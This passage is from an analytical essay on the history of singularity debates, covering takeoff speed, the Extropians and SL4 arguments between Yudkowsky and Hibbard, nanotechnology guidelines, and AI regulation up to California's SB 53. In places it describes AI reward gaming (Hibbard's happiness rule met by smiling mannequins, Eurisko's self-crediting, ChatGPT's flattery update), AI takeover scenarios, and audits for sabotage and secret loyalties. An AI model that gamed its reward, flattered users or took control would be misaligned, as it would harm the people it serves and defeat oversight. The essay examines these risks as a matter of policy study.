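Others on the lists expected a slower transition. One member bet on a long period in which people add so many capabilities to their own minds that they may not notice when their original bodies die. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, defined a soft takeoff as a transition that takes years, and people may still disagree about when it began and ended. In 1998 he had thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely of several possibilities, but he hoped for a soft one because it would be much safer. He thought the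 second most likely possibility was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage very complex software.

Much depends on whether each improvement in AI is harder to make than the last. Yudkowsky once illustrated the singularity with computers that design faster computers, so that each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the speed becomes infinite after four. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that people usually make the easiest improvements first. For example, factory workers learn more slowly over time, and better tools had made chip engineers more productive without speeding up chip progress. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example to introduce feedback, not to make a technical argument.

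To include Hanson's point in the example, suppose that each doubling needs *r* times as much work as the one before, while the designers' speed still doubles each time. The *n*th doubling then takes 2 × (*r*/2)^(*n*−1) years.

| Growth in work per doubling (*r*) | Time for the first three doublings | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 2, 1 and 0.5 years | Infinite speed after 4 years |
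| 1.5 | 2, 1.5 and 1.1 years | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| 2 | 2, 2 and 2 years | Steady doubling |
| 3 | 2, 3 and 4.5 years | Progress slows down |

Hanson asked the list whether anyone had figures for the number of people working on computer hardware. Bloom and colleagues later found, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), that doubling the density of a chip took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, the number of researchers needed rose by roughly 15 per cent each time, or *r* = 1.15. Hanson was therefore right that the work gets harder, but this increase is far too small to prevent acceleration in the model.

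The model's main weakness is its assumption that everything else speeds up along with the designers. In 1998 Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains showed up clearly in their productivity.

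Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports both sides in part. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the research group METR (2025) rated tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that leading models could complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is very fast for a school or a parliament to keep up with, but people had time to notice the change.

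AI's contribution to its own development started small. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve programs, had made one important part of the training of Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. In an experiment METR published that July, sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026 METR wrote that newer tools were probably speeding programmers up, but it could no longer measure the effect well, partly because many programmers did not want to do the comparison tasks without AI. Later that year Anthropic said outright that Claude was speeding up its own development.

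AI development may speed up modestly for years and then rapidly as AI takes over the last tasks done by people. If AI does half of the work on a new model ten times faster than people do, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. If AI does 90 per cent of the work, the job goes 5.3 times faster, and at 99 per cent it goes 9.2 times faster.

The 1999 picture of a singularity that nobody sees coming has not held up, since people now argue about AI every day. But this is little evidence of how long the final rise from human to vastly superhuman intelligence will take, which is all that Yudkowsky's definition of a hard takeoff covers. People may have no time to prepare once that rise begins, although they have had time before it. This favours preparations people can finish early, such as laws, savings and habits of checking evidence, over plans to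 hold a public debate during the rise.

### Can people understand what comes after?

If nothing about life after the singularity is predictable, people cannot know what to learn or which preparations would make things worse. Vinge had called that future unknowable and compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. To get more careful criticism of Vinge's idea, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians list for two weeks in September 1998.

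Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued that people might be able to predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts. He drew an analogy with insects, which presumably understand nothing about humans but behave as if they had a simple model of the world that often works for their purposes. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice, ants and cockroaches have thrived by living with humans.

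This is true but not very comforting. A butterfly that avoids people has no defence against a new insecticide or a field that becomes a car park. Its instincts protect it from dangers like those its ancestors survived, and a superhuman AI may create few such dangers. Finney's successful insects are also a biased sample, because they exclude the species that humans wiped out.

Hanson rejected the comparison with animals, arguing that a goldfish cannot understand people because it lacks abstract thought. Humans have that ability, along with language, computer science and a growing science of the mind. He added that a group can understand things that no member could alone. He expected our view of the future to grow gradually less clear, with no point beyond which nobody can see. He urged Vinge to give up the word "unknowable", which in his view had stopped many intelligent people from thinking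 about the subject.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if the singularity were completely unpredictable, people would have no reason to try to steer it, because they could not guess the effects of their actions. He thought they could predict a good deal. For example, a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. Its creators could also influence its values, and it could reshape the world to fit those values. So anyone who knew the values of the people likely to build it could list a few futures that the world might settle into, which he compared to the ends of railway tracks.

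Bostrom added that people might know where the world was heading and still be unable to imagine life there. If a superintelligence's goal is to create as much pleasure as possible, people can predict that it will do so, but not how it will arrange matter to do it or how the pleasure would feel. His argument also assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine their values. He wrote that failing to do so would require a serious mistake, and most later work on AI safety has been about how easy that mistake is to make.

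Vinge still felt that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he admitted that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible. He described a creature with extraordinarily good intuition, whose top-level decisions might look much like a human's while a vast hidden organisation worked beneath them. He also thought that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death.

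How much of people's preparation remains useful therefore depends on what they learn. Predictions about how superhuman minds will live may be worthless, but some knowledge lasts longer. Someone who learns in 2002 that a very capable machine may pursue a badly chosen goal, and that polite behaviour does not reveal what its goal is, can use both facts when she meets a persuasive AI decades later. Physical and mathematical limits should also still hold. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the debate, noted that even a dominant AI could not signal faster than light, if Einstein's theory is right, or quickly solve certain problems that mathematicians have proved to be hard.

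Alexander Chislenko, another participant, advised people to think of themselves as a process, since those who identify with a fixed self may experience even an improvement as a kind of death. Someone who can make this change may find it easier to accept uploading or enhancement. But those who believe an upload is only a copy would say this advice teaches people to accept their own deaths.

Even this durable knowledge can affect the outcome only if people use it before they lose the power to act. Knowing that a machine's goals may be wrong is useful to a voter, a customer or a programmer, but once a vastly superhuman AI with the wrong goals controls the world, people can use that knowledge only to understand what has happened to them.

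### Waiting for the singularity

Teaching people about the singularity may also make them do less. According to Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg warned the Extropians list in December 1996 that the idea could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky could not believe that anyone would read about the singularity and then just wait for it to happen. To him, the singularity meant that people could stop worrying about the far future and concentrate on the near term.

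Eight months later, Yudkowsky (1997), in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, admitted that Sandberg was right. A professor he knew had liked one of his essays on the singularity, but then wondered whether to retire because everything he did would soon be obsolete. The professor was working on more efficient chickens. Yudkowsky suggested that this work was useful now and that feeding more people would help the world reach the singularity. The professor agreed and decided not to retire. Yudkowsky said he did not understand what had happened and asked the list how to present the idea without it happening again.

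One conversation cannot show how common such reactions are, and the professor changed his mind as soon as someone gave him a reason. But most readers of an essay cannot talk to its author before deciding to retire early. The professor also had a point, because if machines will soon do all research better than people, some long projects are a waste of time. His mistake was to apply this to chickens that would feed people in the meantime.

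In 1998 Sandberg explained the danger more fully. People use "singularity" in at least three senses: a transformation into something beyond the human, the point where progress starts to slow, and a horizon that forecasts cannot reach. He thought the first was the most dangerous because it is so overwhelming. It makes many people feel helpless before something that seems all-powerful and inevitable, and they end discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God.

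Yudkowsky's contribution to the 1998 debate could have had this effect. He wrote that the singularity happens to every intelligent species that does not destroy itself first, and that it is a good thing. Vinge was attracted to this view but wary of it, noting that many successful ideologies have claimed, rightly or wrongly, that something is both good and bound to happen. By 2002 Yudkowsky was criticising Kurzweil for combining much the same claims.

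In *The Singularity Principles* (2022), the British futurist David Wood described a "Singularity Shadow", a set of confusions and bad habits that surround the idea and put sensible people off it. Some enthusiasts treat the date as fixed, others treat a good outcome as certain, and others are so absorbed in the singularity that they neglect present problems. Wood wanted people to see both the timing and the result as open, so that they would work to influence them. This widens Sandberg's warning, because the shadow also discourages people who might have helped but do not want to join what looks like a cult.

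People can also be passive because they think one person's contribution is too small to matter. In April 2002 Yudkowsky argued that an altruist should ask whether personal effort can raise the probability of the singularity by 0.001 percentage points, and that it makes little difference whether the starting figure is 95 or 5 per cent. With six billion people alive, he valued that increase at about 60,000 lives. Dave Sill, who quoted him, replied that all motivation is ultimately selfish and that caring more about others than oneself is irrational.

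Sill's view of human nature is too bleak, but the exchange shows why it is hard to overcome passivity with arithmetic. An effort worth 60,000 lives to an altruist is worth only one chance in 100,000 to someone who cares only about survival, which may be too little to justify giving up an evening. To get such people to act, a campaign has to offer them something else, such as a better job, good company or protection from nearer dangers.

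### How much could preparation add?

A simple calculation shows how far the disagreement over speed can affect the value of preparing people. Let *h* be the chance of a hard takeoff. For illustration, suppose preparation raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.20 if progress is slow and by 0.02 if it is fast. The expected gain is then

(1 − *h*) × 0.20 + *h* × 0.02.

| Chance of a hard takeoff (*h*) | Gain from the slow case | Gain from the fast case | Total gain |
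|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.006 | 0.146 |

Someone who thinks a hard takeoff is 90 per cent likely expects preparation to add 3.8 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent expects almost 15. They could therefore disagree about whether to spend a million dollars on public lectures or on programmers, even if they agreed about everything else. Even the smaller gain is large by Yudkowsky's count, since 3.8 per cent of six billion people is 228 million. But neither gain is close to deciding the outcome, which would require 100 percentage points.

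The table also shows that more than half of the gain comes from the slow case, even when that case has only a 10 per cent chance. A teacher who expects a hard takeoff should therefore still plan lessons mostly for a slow one. Programmers, however, have a reason to plan for a hard takeoff even if they expect a slow one. Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that would grow slowly within a human economy, and Yudkowsky hoped to convince him that it made sense to "overdesign" for a very rapid rise.

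The calculation leaves out several disagreements. It assumes that preparation helps, but Yudkowsky feared that public attention would turn into panic. If preparation lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.10 in a slow singularity and raises it by 0.02 in a fast one, the net effect is a loss of 0.064 at *h* = 0.3 and a gain of 0.008 at *h* = 0.9. A public that had learned the wrong things would then do the most harm in a slow singularity.

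Preparation may also change *h* itself. Suppose that without preparation the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 if progress is slow and 0.2 if it is fast. If an informed public presses companies to be more careful, and this lowers *h* from 0.9 to 0.8, the total gain rises from 0.038 to 0.086. But if public pressure holds back research while computers keep improving, a later AI may rise faster once somebody builds it, as Yudkowsky predicted, and *h* goes up. In reply to Moore, one member of the Extropians list made the related argument that opponents of new technology could only delay it and drive it underground, which would leave most of humanity "unawares and unprepared".

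Speed is also a matter of degree. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which AI programmers surpass the best humans in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Nine months would be enough time for people to panic, protest and change jobs, but hardly enough to negotiate a treaty or retrain a workforce. With only one figure for "slow" and one for "fast", readers cannot tell which kinds of preparation would work in between.

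Finally, people may disagree about what a good outcome is. Damien Broderick found the idea of a Sysop offensive under any name, while Yudkowsky hoped for one. Even if they agreed on every number in the table, they could still want to teach the public opposite lessons.

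## Preparing institutions: the political case against relying on a guide

An informed public can urge a laboratory to be careful, but it needs laws, inspectors and courts to make the laboratory comply. Some critics of Yudkowsky's plan thought a well-made AI was not enough either, because whoever paid for it would decide whom it served. Technologists had already debated how far to rely on law in the case of nanotechnology.

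### Rules for machines that copy themselves

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year he published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about building objects atom by atom. They wanted to prepare society for nanotechnology and other powerful technologies. Drexler expected a ban in one country to drive research underground or abroad, according to *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the institute's account of its early work. He preferred sealed laboratories for dangerous experiments and "fact forums" in which impartial juries would settle the scientific facts before anyone made policy.

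In February 1999 twelve people, including Drexler and Peterson, met for a weekend in Monterey, California, to draft rules for the field. The main rule in the June 2000 version of the *Foresight Guidelines* was that no artificial machine should be able to copy itself in the natural environment. Designers could make each machine depend on an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or on a radio signal. They could also encrypt its instructions so that any copying error would scramble them, making the faulty copy fail instead of evolving.

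The drafters wanted developers to adopt the rules voluntarily at first. They pointed to the American genetic engineering guidelines of the 1970s, which privately funded laboratories followed although they did not have to. They also suggested cheaper insurance for companies that complied. Zyvex, an early nanotechnology company, went further in an endorsement that the Foresight Institute published, saying that funding agencies should demand a pledge to follow the rules.

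The group declined to endorse a treaty. It reasoned that if a ban were 99.99 per cent effective, the remaining 0.01 per cent would develop the technology alone. But it hoped that later versions would be precise enough to become law, with surprise inspections and stiff penalties.

Nobody found out whether the rules worked, because nobody built a machine they applied to. The Foresight Institute explained that Version 4 was a set of scorecards that companies and regulators could use to rate their own compliance. A careful company may notice something it forgot when it fills one in, but a careless company can still rate itself fully compliant.

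### Joy's call to give up knowledge

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, helped revise the guidelines in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. He had already concluded that much more was necessary. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, his article in *Wired* that April, Joy (2000) called some of Drexler's safeguards naive. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would protect the planet like an immune system. Joy replied that such a shield might attack the living things it was supposed to protect, as a faulty immune system does.

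He saw what he called relinquishment as the only realistic option. People would limit the most dangerous technologies by restricting their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His best precedent was that the United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realised that such weapons were hard to invent but easy to copy, so its own research would eventually arm its enemies. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed.

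Joy admitted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in a few national laboratories, whereas companies everywhere were pursuing the newer technologies for profit. Inspectors would have to check computer networks as well as buildings, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to take something like a doctor's oath and report violations even if doing so ruined their careers.

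His precedent, the treaty on biological weapons, was weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Still, the treaty made biological weapons shameful, and most countries never built any. Whether that counts as success depends on how much harm a single country that breaks the treaty can do.

The environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama also called for a moratorium, according to *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004). In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that these technologies were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

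### The 2001 case against laws and bans

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky rejected both regulation and relinquishment. He argued that an inspector could check compliance with Foresight's encryption rule by reading a blueprint, but that his design for a Friendly AI depended on matters no inspector could see, such as whether the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their reasons to the machine. He compared a law regulating Friendly AI to one that orders programmers to write modular code, meaning code in self-contained parts. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do it anyway, and the law can only force the others to write code that looks modular.

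He also expected legislators to choose the wrong rules. Almost every proposal he had heard would make some part of an AI "unbreakable" or "absolute", like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, and he thought people found such words comforting. Legislators who pictured an AI as a prisoner would see its ability to change its own goals as a loophole. In his design, the AI would use that ability to correct its programmers' mistakes.

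Yudkowsky recognised that a board of experts could be useful if it knew more than the least competent of the leading projects, even if it knew no more than the best researchers. But he feared the chaos it would cause by imposing its ideas on all the other projects.

A calculation shows when this fear is justified. Suppose that nine careful projects each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 50 per cent chance. A clumsy board makes all ten follow the same rules, which leaves each with a 5 per cent chance. If every project finishes and any of them can destroy the world, the board raises humanity's chance of survival from 42 to 60 per cent, even though it makes nine of the ten projects more dangerous. If only the first project to finish matters, and it is one of the careful ones, the board raises the risk from 2 to 5 per cent. Yudkowsky trusted that the smartest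 researchers would have the most advanced projects, so his argument depends on those researchers finishing first and being careful as well as smart.

Yudkowsky's argument against relinquishment began with Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could end world hunger much more easily. In practice, the United States and most other countries might ban AI while computers kept improving. AI could then be built by countries that ignored the ban, later by smaller groups, and eventually by a lone hacker in a basement. The leading project would probably belong to people who cared less about safety. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could stop progress in computing should first get rid of nuclear weapons, which have hardly any civilian use.

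He accepted that public hostility might keep a technology such as human cloning rare and expensive. That would be a success for opponents of cloning, because a few secret clones would hardly change society. Keeping AI rare and expensive would not help in the same way, because somebody has to build it only once.

In 2000, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute raised a practical difficulty with permitting useful software but forbidding general intelligence. He asked whether the government would "watch every line of code that every hacker on the planet types in."

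Yudkowsky recommended "selective support" instead of laws. This means choosing the technology one wants to arrive first and speeding it up. Supporters can make a difference without first winning a vote. This was a sensible plan for a small charity, but if a company was two years ahead and ignored safety, donations to a more careful project would not slow it down.

### Hibbard's objections

On 9 May 2003, Hibbard told the SL4 list that the institute had overlooked the importance of politics. The singularity would change who held power, so people who already had power would try to control it. Corporations would build AIs that valued profit, and governments would build AIs that valued military and political strength. The researchers' good intentions would not prevent this, because rich organisations could hire the researchers, buy their ideas or have a government seize their work. Hibbard wanted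 a public movement strong enough to win regulation and an agency to enforce it, as earlier movements had done for dangerous cars and pollution.

He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. He thought the dangerous ones would be those that could form close relationships with huge numbers of people. Both predictions look very good today. AI companies spend billions of dollars on single data centres, and many people confide in chatbots.

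Hibbard complained that a wealthy organisation could choose its AI's values, partly because the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. The full definition of Friendliness was no help with a young AI, because only a superintelligence could know most humans well enough to apply it. Yudkowsky agreed the next day that the theory was unfinished and called this alarming. He wrote that a young AI should not be acting in the world, but that if it had to, it should probably do what its programmer said, which did not address Hibbard's worry about programmers' employers.

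Finally, Hibbard thought Yudkowsky's model of intelligence relied too much on Bayesian reasoning and too little on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Yudkowsky answered that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning. This technical dispute mattered politically because Hibbard believed that an AI's rewards determine whether it is safe, and a law can specify rewards. Yudkowsky thought safety depended on how an AI reasons about its own goals, which is much harder to specify in a law.

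Yudkowsky's main reply was that accidents were a bigger danger than greed. He thought anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented all humanity. In his view, a company that tried to build a profit-seeking superintelligence would show that it did not understand the problem, and its machine would kill everyone, including its owners. He therefore described people fighting over an AI's values as fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

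He attributed six assumptions about AI to Hibbard and rejected them all:

- AIs are tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
- An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same technology.
- AIs improve gradually and together, with no sudden takeoff.
- Anyone can give an AI any values they like.
- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
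- The choices that officials could understand and control are important enough to be worth voting on.

Hibbard denied holding several of these views. He said he had never claimed that building a safe AI was easy, and he compared inspecting one to inspecting a nuclear power station, a difficult job that the public expects government workers to do.

By 2026 each of them had been partly right. Several companies had models of roughly similar ability, and more computing power usually produced better ones, which fits the assumptions Yudkowsky rejected. But he was right that nobody could reliably give an AI exactly the values they wanted, or prove that it was safe by examining it. That is a serious problem for a licensing system, because AI developers can't give an inspector calculations to check like the ones engineers use to explain why a reactor is stable.

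The suicide argument also applies only to an AI powerful enough to kill its owners. In July 2025 users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. A powerful owner can evidently gain influence through an AI without destroying the world. Yudkowsky had allowed for such cases in 2003 but considered them ordinary politics.

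Ben Goertzel suggested that the two men disagreed mainly about the speed of takeoff. Regulation and careful peer review might help in a soft takeoff, while the institute's advice was more relevant to a hard one. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring. Hibbard agreed that timing was crucial. He thought the first intelligent machines were decades away and expected the singularity to follow years or decades after them. He also thought there would be no serious demand for regulation until those machines arrived, but he wrote that governments would react if they had time.

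### One enforceable rule

On 26 May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe singularity more likely. He said that no one who had proposed regulating AI had ever met this challenge. Three days later Hibbard offered a draft, warning that he had no experience of law or politics.

His rule covered any machine that could learn and perform more than about 10^15 operations per second. It required human happiness to be the machine's only initial goal. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the machine would learn to increase that happiness. Weather models and other harmless programs could get exemptions.

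In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines, much as only the government may build nuclear weapons. In the milder version, private projects could get a licence, but inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove they were complying. Since there were few chip factories, the government could require powerful chips to stop working in large clusters that had no inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI experts, and feuds between the experts would make this easier. Treaties would set up international inspectors like those for nuclear energy.

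Yudkowsky answered that the rule would be fatal, and Hibbard quoted his answer the next day. A superintelligence could satisfy the rule with a drug that made everyone look happy, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with smiling faces. The AI would seem safe while it was too weak to replace people with mannequins. Hibbard replied that a truly intelligent machine would learn that human happiness comes from family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He said he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice but was not tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

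Hibbard's example doesn't justify the rule. He cares about his wife and treats her voice as evidence of how she feels. A machine whose reward comes from the recognition program may understand what makes people happy and still choose whatever gets the highest score. Eurisko's self-crediting rule was an earlier, small example of this problem. A similar problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval of its answers, a reward close to the one in Hibbard's draft.

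If Congress had passed the draft, that would have confirmed Yudkowsky's prediction that legislators would adopt a plausible rule that does not work. But his objection concerned only the goal Hibbard wanted to prescribe. A different rule could use the same threshold, chip controls, licences and inspectors.

Hibbard also answered the objection that outlaws would win. He argued that a secret project would have to hide its computers and experts, while an official one might have a budget like the military's. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem" and hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing. However, political freedom has declined around the world since about 2006, according to yearly surveys by the American organisation Freedom House.

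### Should the public have a say?

The quarrel was most bitter over democracy. On 21 May 2003 Samantha Atkins wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, so trusting them in such a matter was touching but unwise. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May that "there is no divine right of democracy". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew.

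Hibbard saw contempt for ordinary people in both messages. They reminded him of arguments with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising actual humans always cause misery when they gain power.

Samantha Atkins's argument would apply equally to aviation. Most passengers could not explain why an aeroplane stays up, but they can vote for a government that employs people who can, and they can tell when too many aeroplanes crash. Yudkowsky's point about Congress is more serious, because an official who wrongly feels confident may do great harm. But AI researchers can make the same mistake. Yudkowsky later admitted that in 2001 he had argued for going ahead at full speed without knowing how to build a safe AI. A law requiring him to convince a sceptical outsider might have exposed his mistake sooner.

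Three years later, before a public conference on the singularity at Stanford, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce Yudkowsky's design without governments. The Sysop would have done almost exactly what Hibbard described, although Yudkowsky thought of it as protection rather than conquest. Selective support would not have solved this enforcement problem, since persuading most projects to be careful would not restrain one that refused.

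### Politics as a substitute for salvation

James Hughes, a sociologist and former head of the World Transhumanist Association, agreed with Hibbard in May 2006 that people discussing superintelligence had given regulation too little attention. He later explained this neglect as a form of millennialism, the belief that a sudden event will soon end the old world and begin a perfect one.

Hughes thought many believers in the singularity expected it to arrive whatever people did, just as religious millennialists expect prophecy to fulfil itself. This belief, he argued, made politics seem pointless. Believers saw governments as too slow and stupid to help, so they thought only a few programmers could save the world. He called the Singularity Institute's version of this belief "messianic", describing the institute as a nearly monastic group building a machine to rescue humanity, and considered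 its project magical thinking. He also thought the idea of inevitable progress helped explain the singularity's appeal to libertarians. Among transhumanists in general, however, his surveys found twice as many people on the left as conservatives and libertarians combined.

A forecast can resemble a prophecy and still be correct, so the comparison to prophecy does not show that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. It also fits Kurzweil better than Yudkowsky, who insisted the outcome depended on what people did. But Hughes was right about the effect on politics, because someone who expects a machine to solve every problem as soon as it arrives has little reason to spend ten years setting up an inspectorate.

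Hughes also worried about violence. Anarchists who attacked nanotechnology researchers in 2011 had named the Singularity Institute among their targets. This is another reason for lawful oversight, because it gives frightened people something to demand other than shutting down laboratories.

Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started in 2009, might have filled part of the gap. Housed at a NASA research centre in California and supported by Google, it aimed to teach leaders to use fast-growing technologies to solve humanity's biggest problems. Hughes was unimpressed because he saw entrepreneurs paying tens of thousands of dollars to meet investors and hear that their own companies were the key to a better world. The courses may have produced useful inventions, but they prepared people to speed up the change rather than govern it.

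### From one rule to many institutions

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) asks how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are. It does not propose a law or choose a political ideology. In its notation, someone who now gives an aim the weight *X* should give it the weight *f*(*X*) under the new conditions. Suppose a socialist gives economic equality a weight of 8 and a libertarian gives it 2. If superintelligence makes equality one point more important to both, they move to 9 and 3. They still disagree, but both should accept a policy that goes slightly further toward equality.

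"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" recommends which way policy should move from each starting point. For example, it gives more weight than usual to avoiding destruction by AI and preventing a race in which developers neglect safety. It also recommends that governments practise international cooperation on present problems before they need it for larger ones. The method identifies common ground but gives little guidance on how far to go, which is usually what legislators fight about. The paper also considers favouring a path that gives a single actor enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency. That would revive most of the objections to a Sysop, whether the actor was a machine or a government.

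Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, a list that a research organisation published in 2026, is much more specific. It contains eight projects, including these:

- An independent organisation would test whether AI models behave as their developers promise, especially when someone asks for help in seizing power.
- Another would audit models for sabotage and secret loyalties.
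- A broker would make binding deals with AIs that have the wrong goals, rewarding them for admitting it while they are still too weak to take over.
- AI researchers would form a coalition and threaten to stop working for any company or government that crossed agreed limits.

The last idea reverses Hibbard's worry about employers by relying on researchers' influence over them. Researchers have this influence as long as they are hard to replace, but Forethought expects them to lose most of it once AI can do their work. A coalition formed after that could not pressure employers by withholding its members' work.

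Forethought also suggested dividing the Solar System's resources among everyone alive, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would have done, but keeping a portion for future generations. It would leave such matters to space law and a research institute. One reader still called the list "second coming/prepper level stuff", a comparison with religion like the one Hughes had made earlier.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI policy should aim above all at resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan urged institutional reform without assuming that superintelligence would remake society. They expected AI to keep improving quickly, but thought the pace of its effects would depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its abilities.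 They called resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. A hospital that can work on paper for a week, for example, can survive a cyberattack whether a criminal, a careless company or an AI caused it. Such preparations are useful even if every forecast about superintelligence is wrong, but they would achieve little against a machine vastly more intelligent than everyone defending against it.

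### The laws that legislators passed

Yudkowsky made his predictions about regulation when no legislature was seriously considering it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, and New York followed with a similar one in December. The table compares the AI Act and SB 53 with Hibbard's draft.

| | Hibbard's draft | EU AI Act (largest models) | California's SB 53 |
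|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI it covers | Learning machines that perform more than about 10^15 operations per second | Models whose training took more than 10^25 operations | Models whose training took more than 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Give the machine human happiness as its only initial goal | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and report critical incidents |
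| Does the developer need a licence? | Yes, or only the government may build it | No | No |

Hibbard's threshold measured a machine's speed, while the later ones measure the total number of operations used in training. A machine running at his limit would need more than 300 years to reach the European threshold. His limit, which he had said was a guess, was far too low for modern computing, because a single leading AI chip from 2022 can perform about 10^15 operations per second.

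Yudkowsky was wrong about what legislators would choose. Neither law imposes anything like Asimov's rules or tells developers which theory of safety to use. Legislators largely avoided the problem by requiring companies to write and follow their own safety plans. An earlier Californian bill probably came closest to the restraints he feared. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

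He was right that no law can guarantee a Friendly AI. A company could publish an excellent plan, follow it, report every incident on time, and still build a machine with lethal goals. But a guarantee is too much to ask of a law. Restaurant inspections make food poisoning less common without eliminating it. SB 53 gives some legal protection to an employee who knows that a company is hiding a catastrophic danger and reports it. A court can also establish whether a company lied about its tests, even though inspectors may not be able to verify an AI's values.

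The laws resemble Hibbard's later work more than his draft. He spent years arguing that AI companies should be open about what their systems do, mostly in articles that newspapers turned down, as he recorded in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*. In 2012 the Singularity Institute gave him a prize for a paper on AI safety, and he became a research associate there that December. He was also right about the timing. In 2003 he predicted a wait of decades. Chatbots that impressed the public appeared in 2022, and governments began to act within two years.

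No major power has banned advanced AI, so it remains uncertain whether a ban would favour those who ignore it. American limits on selling AI chips to China, which began in October 2022, provide some evidence. Smugglers got round them, and Chinese companies continued to build strong models. But in 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, one of those companies, said that its main problem was the chip restrictions, not money. So a control can hold back even the people who evade it, at least while they depend on a product that few factories can make.

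Yudkowsky had expected cheaper computers to put AI within a lone hacker's reach, but the leading projects came to need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which made them as visible as Hibbard had predicted. This visibility may not last, since better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. In their 2025 book calling for an international halt, Yudkowsky and Soares suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips perform roughly 10^16 operations per second, about ten times the limit that Hibbard had proposed to Yudkowsky in 2003.
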